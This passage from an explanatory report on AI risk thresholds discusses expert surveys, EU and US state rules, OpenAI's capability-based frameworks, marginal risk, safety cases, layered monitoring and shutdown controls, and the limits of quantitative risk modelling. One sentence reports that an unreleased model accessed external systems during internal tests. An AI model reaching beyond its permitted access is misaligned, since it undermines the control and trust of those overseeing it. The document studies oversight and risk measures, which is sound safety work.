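| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The participants supported the British arrangement of an upper limit, a lower limit and a duty to reduce risk in between. They were less sure how to justify a number. They mildly supported using expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and thresholds from other industries, with averages of about 0.6 for each. But they agreed more strongly, at 0.82, that thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI. They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving.

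Experts disagreed about Koessler and colleagues' method of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Private-sector participants gave it an average rating of −0.08, while everyone else gave it 0.70. This difference may be partly because a company that has to derive its capability thresholds from a stated risk must disclose how much danger it is willing to impose.

The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea, because nobody asked the participants whether they agreed with that. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied it. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey is more useful as evidence about who should set the threshold. Experts who disagreed about much else opposed leaving it to the companies, which would bear little of the loss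 from a catastrophe.

### What laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies much of the choice about which risks are acceptable. Developers who sign it must define criteria for acceptable systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models) and apply them with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards until it is acceptable, halt deployment, or withdraw the model.

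According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and people who get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer's limit is 10⁻⁶ per year, later improvements could triple the risk, and attackers who defeat some safeguards could double it. The developer should then accept an estimate of at most about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit such margins.

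The Code sets no numerical limit. Developers may express their estimates as probabilities, as scores such as "moderate", or as entries in a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Two companies could both report a moderate risk even if the probabilities they had in mind differed by a factor of a thousand. Both would comply with the Code, and a regulator could not tell which was safer. In aviation, by contrast, the government sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

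American state laws define the harm more precisely than its probability. California's Senate Bill 53, as summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers have to assess such risks and publish how they reduce them. New York's RAISE Act requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The British guidance for industrial sites uses almost the same number of deaths but adds a frequency. Without a frequency, a law can make a company disclose its reasoning but can't establish that the remaining risk is too high. California's definition also puts an accident with 60 deaths in the same class as human extinction, for which any sensible limit on probability would be much lower.

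### What companies state instead of probabilities

The largest AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

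"Sufficiently minimized" resembles the British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, but it has no upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost, and no test for when the next precaution would be too expensive. The company's leaders decide what is sufficient. They may decide well, but outsiders can't check because there is no written standard.

The capability levels are more concrete. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evaluators can test for this ability, and reaching the level obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. The probability that Astra will take part in a disastrous attack also depends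 on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair their systems.

These frameworks are also influencing regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies parts of the *Preparedness Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI has also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. Capability thresholds can go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

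Outside graders can compare what the companies do. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade, OpenAI led in risk assessment, and three companies failed. Such grades put pressure on the worst performers, but having the best grade in the industry doesn't show that a company is safe enough.

Many developers also use *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline case. A good argument for this is that if anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding a new one loses its benefits and prevents little harm. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

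The difficulty with marginal risk is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves allows risk to build up. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the twentieth successor could be 6.7 times as risky as the original. Two competitors can produce the same increase if each uses the other's latest model as the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, prevents this, but it becomes harder to estimate as the world changes. Marginal risk is useful for comparing two options a developer has today, but it can't replace a limit on total risk.

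*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to show how the evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step. But a safety case can't set the standard for acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is unacceptable.

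OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

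OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, restrictions on what it can access, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It depends mainly on restricted access and monitoring during research, when it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, and more on alignment and filters after release.

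In one quantified part of the procedure, a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can measure this delay repeatedly and shorten it, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone notices the danger in time and on how much harm the model can do before then.

### How far quantification has come

Companies could state probabilities only if someone knew how to calculate them. Nuclear engineers have calculated the probability of accidents since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They break an accident into smaller events, such as a failed pump or a closed valve, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method suits AI poorly because a general-purpose AI has no fixed set of tasks or failures, whereas engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can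 fail. The AI's abilities can also change suddenly, and the harm depends on how people use it.

Researchers have made the most progress on cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that divides an attack into steps and uses historical data to estimate how often attackers succeed without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI model with a given test score would improve the chance of success at each step. A computer simulation combines their estimates by repeatedly drawing random values, which gives a range for the expected damage per year. Researchers have built nine of these risk models, which can help a company find the step where a safeguard would prevent the most damage.

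A range of this kind is far from a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an attack has six steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three. If all six estimates were too low by that much, the result would be too low by a factor of 729, so the true probability could be about 7 × 10⁻⁵ when the estimate is 10⁻⁷. That is far above a limit of 10⁻⁶. Most current risk models also assume that their quantities are independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. With ten quantities, 45 pairs might be related.

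The evidence may get worse as AI spreads. To estimate how much AI adds to the danger, analysts need to know how often attacks succeed without it, but attackers increasingly use AI in ways that leave no trace. Loss of control has no historical record. Experts can still give probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to make informed judgments without data to check them against.

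Combining the risks is another unsolved problem. Companies usually judge the acceptability of each risk separately. If a framework covered five kinds of catastrophe and accepted 10⁻⁶ per year for each, the total could be 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Ziosi and colleagues note that company frameworks often have no rule for the total, or leave it implicit. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a model whose other risks are low. It should be enough when the harm is irreversible, because a low risk of cybercrime does not compensate for a high risk of extinction.
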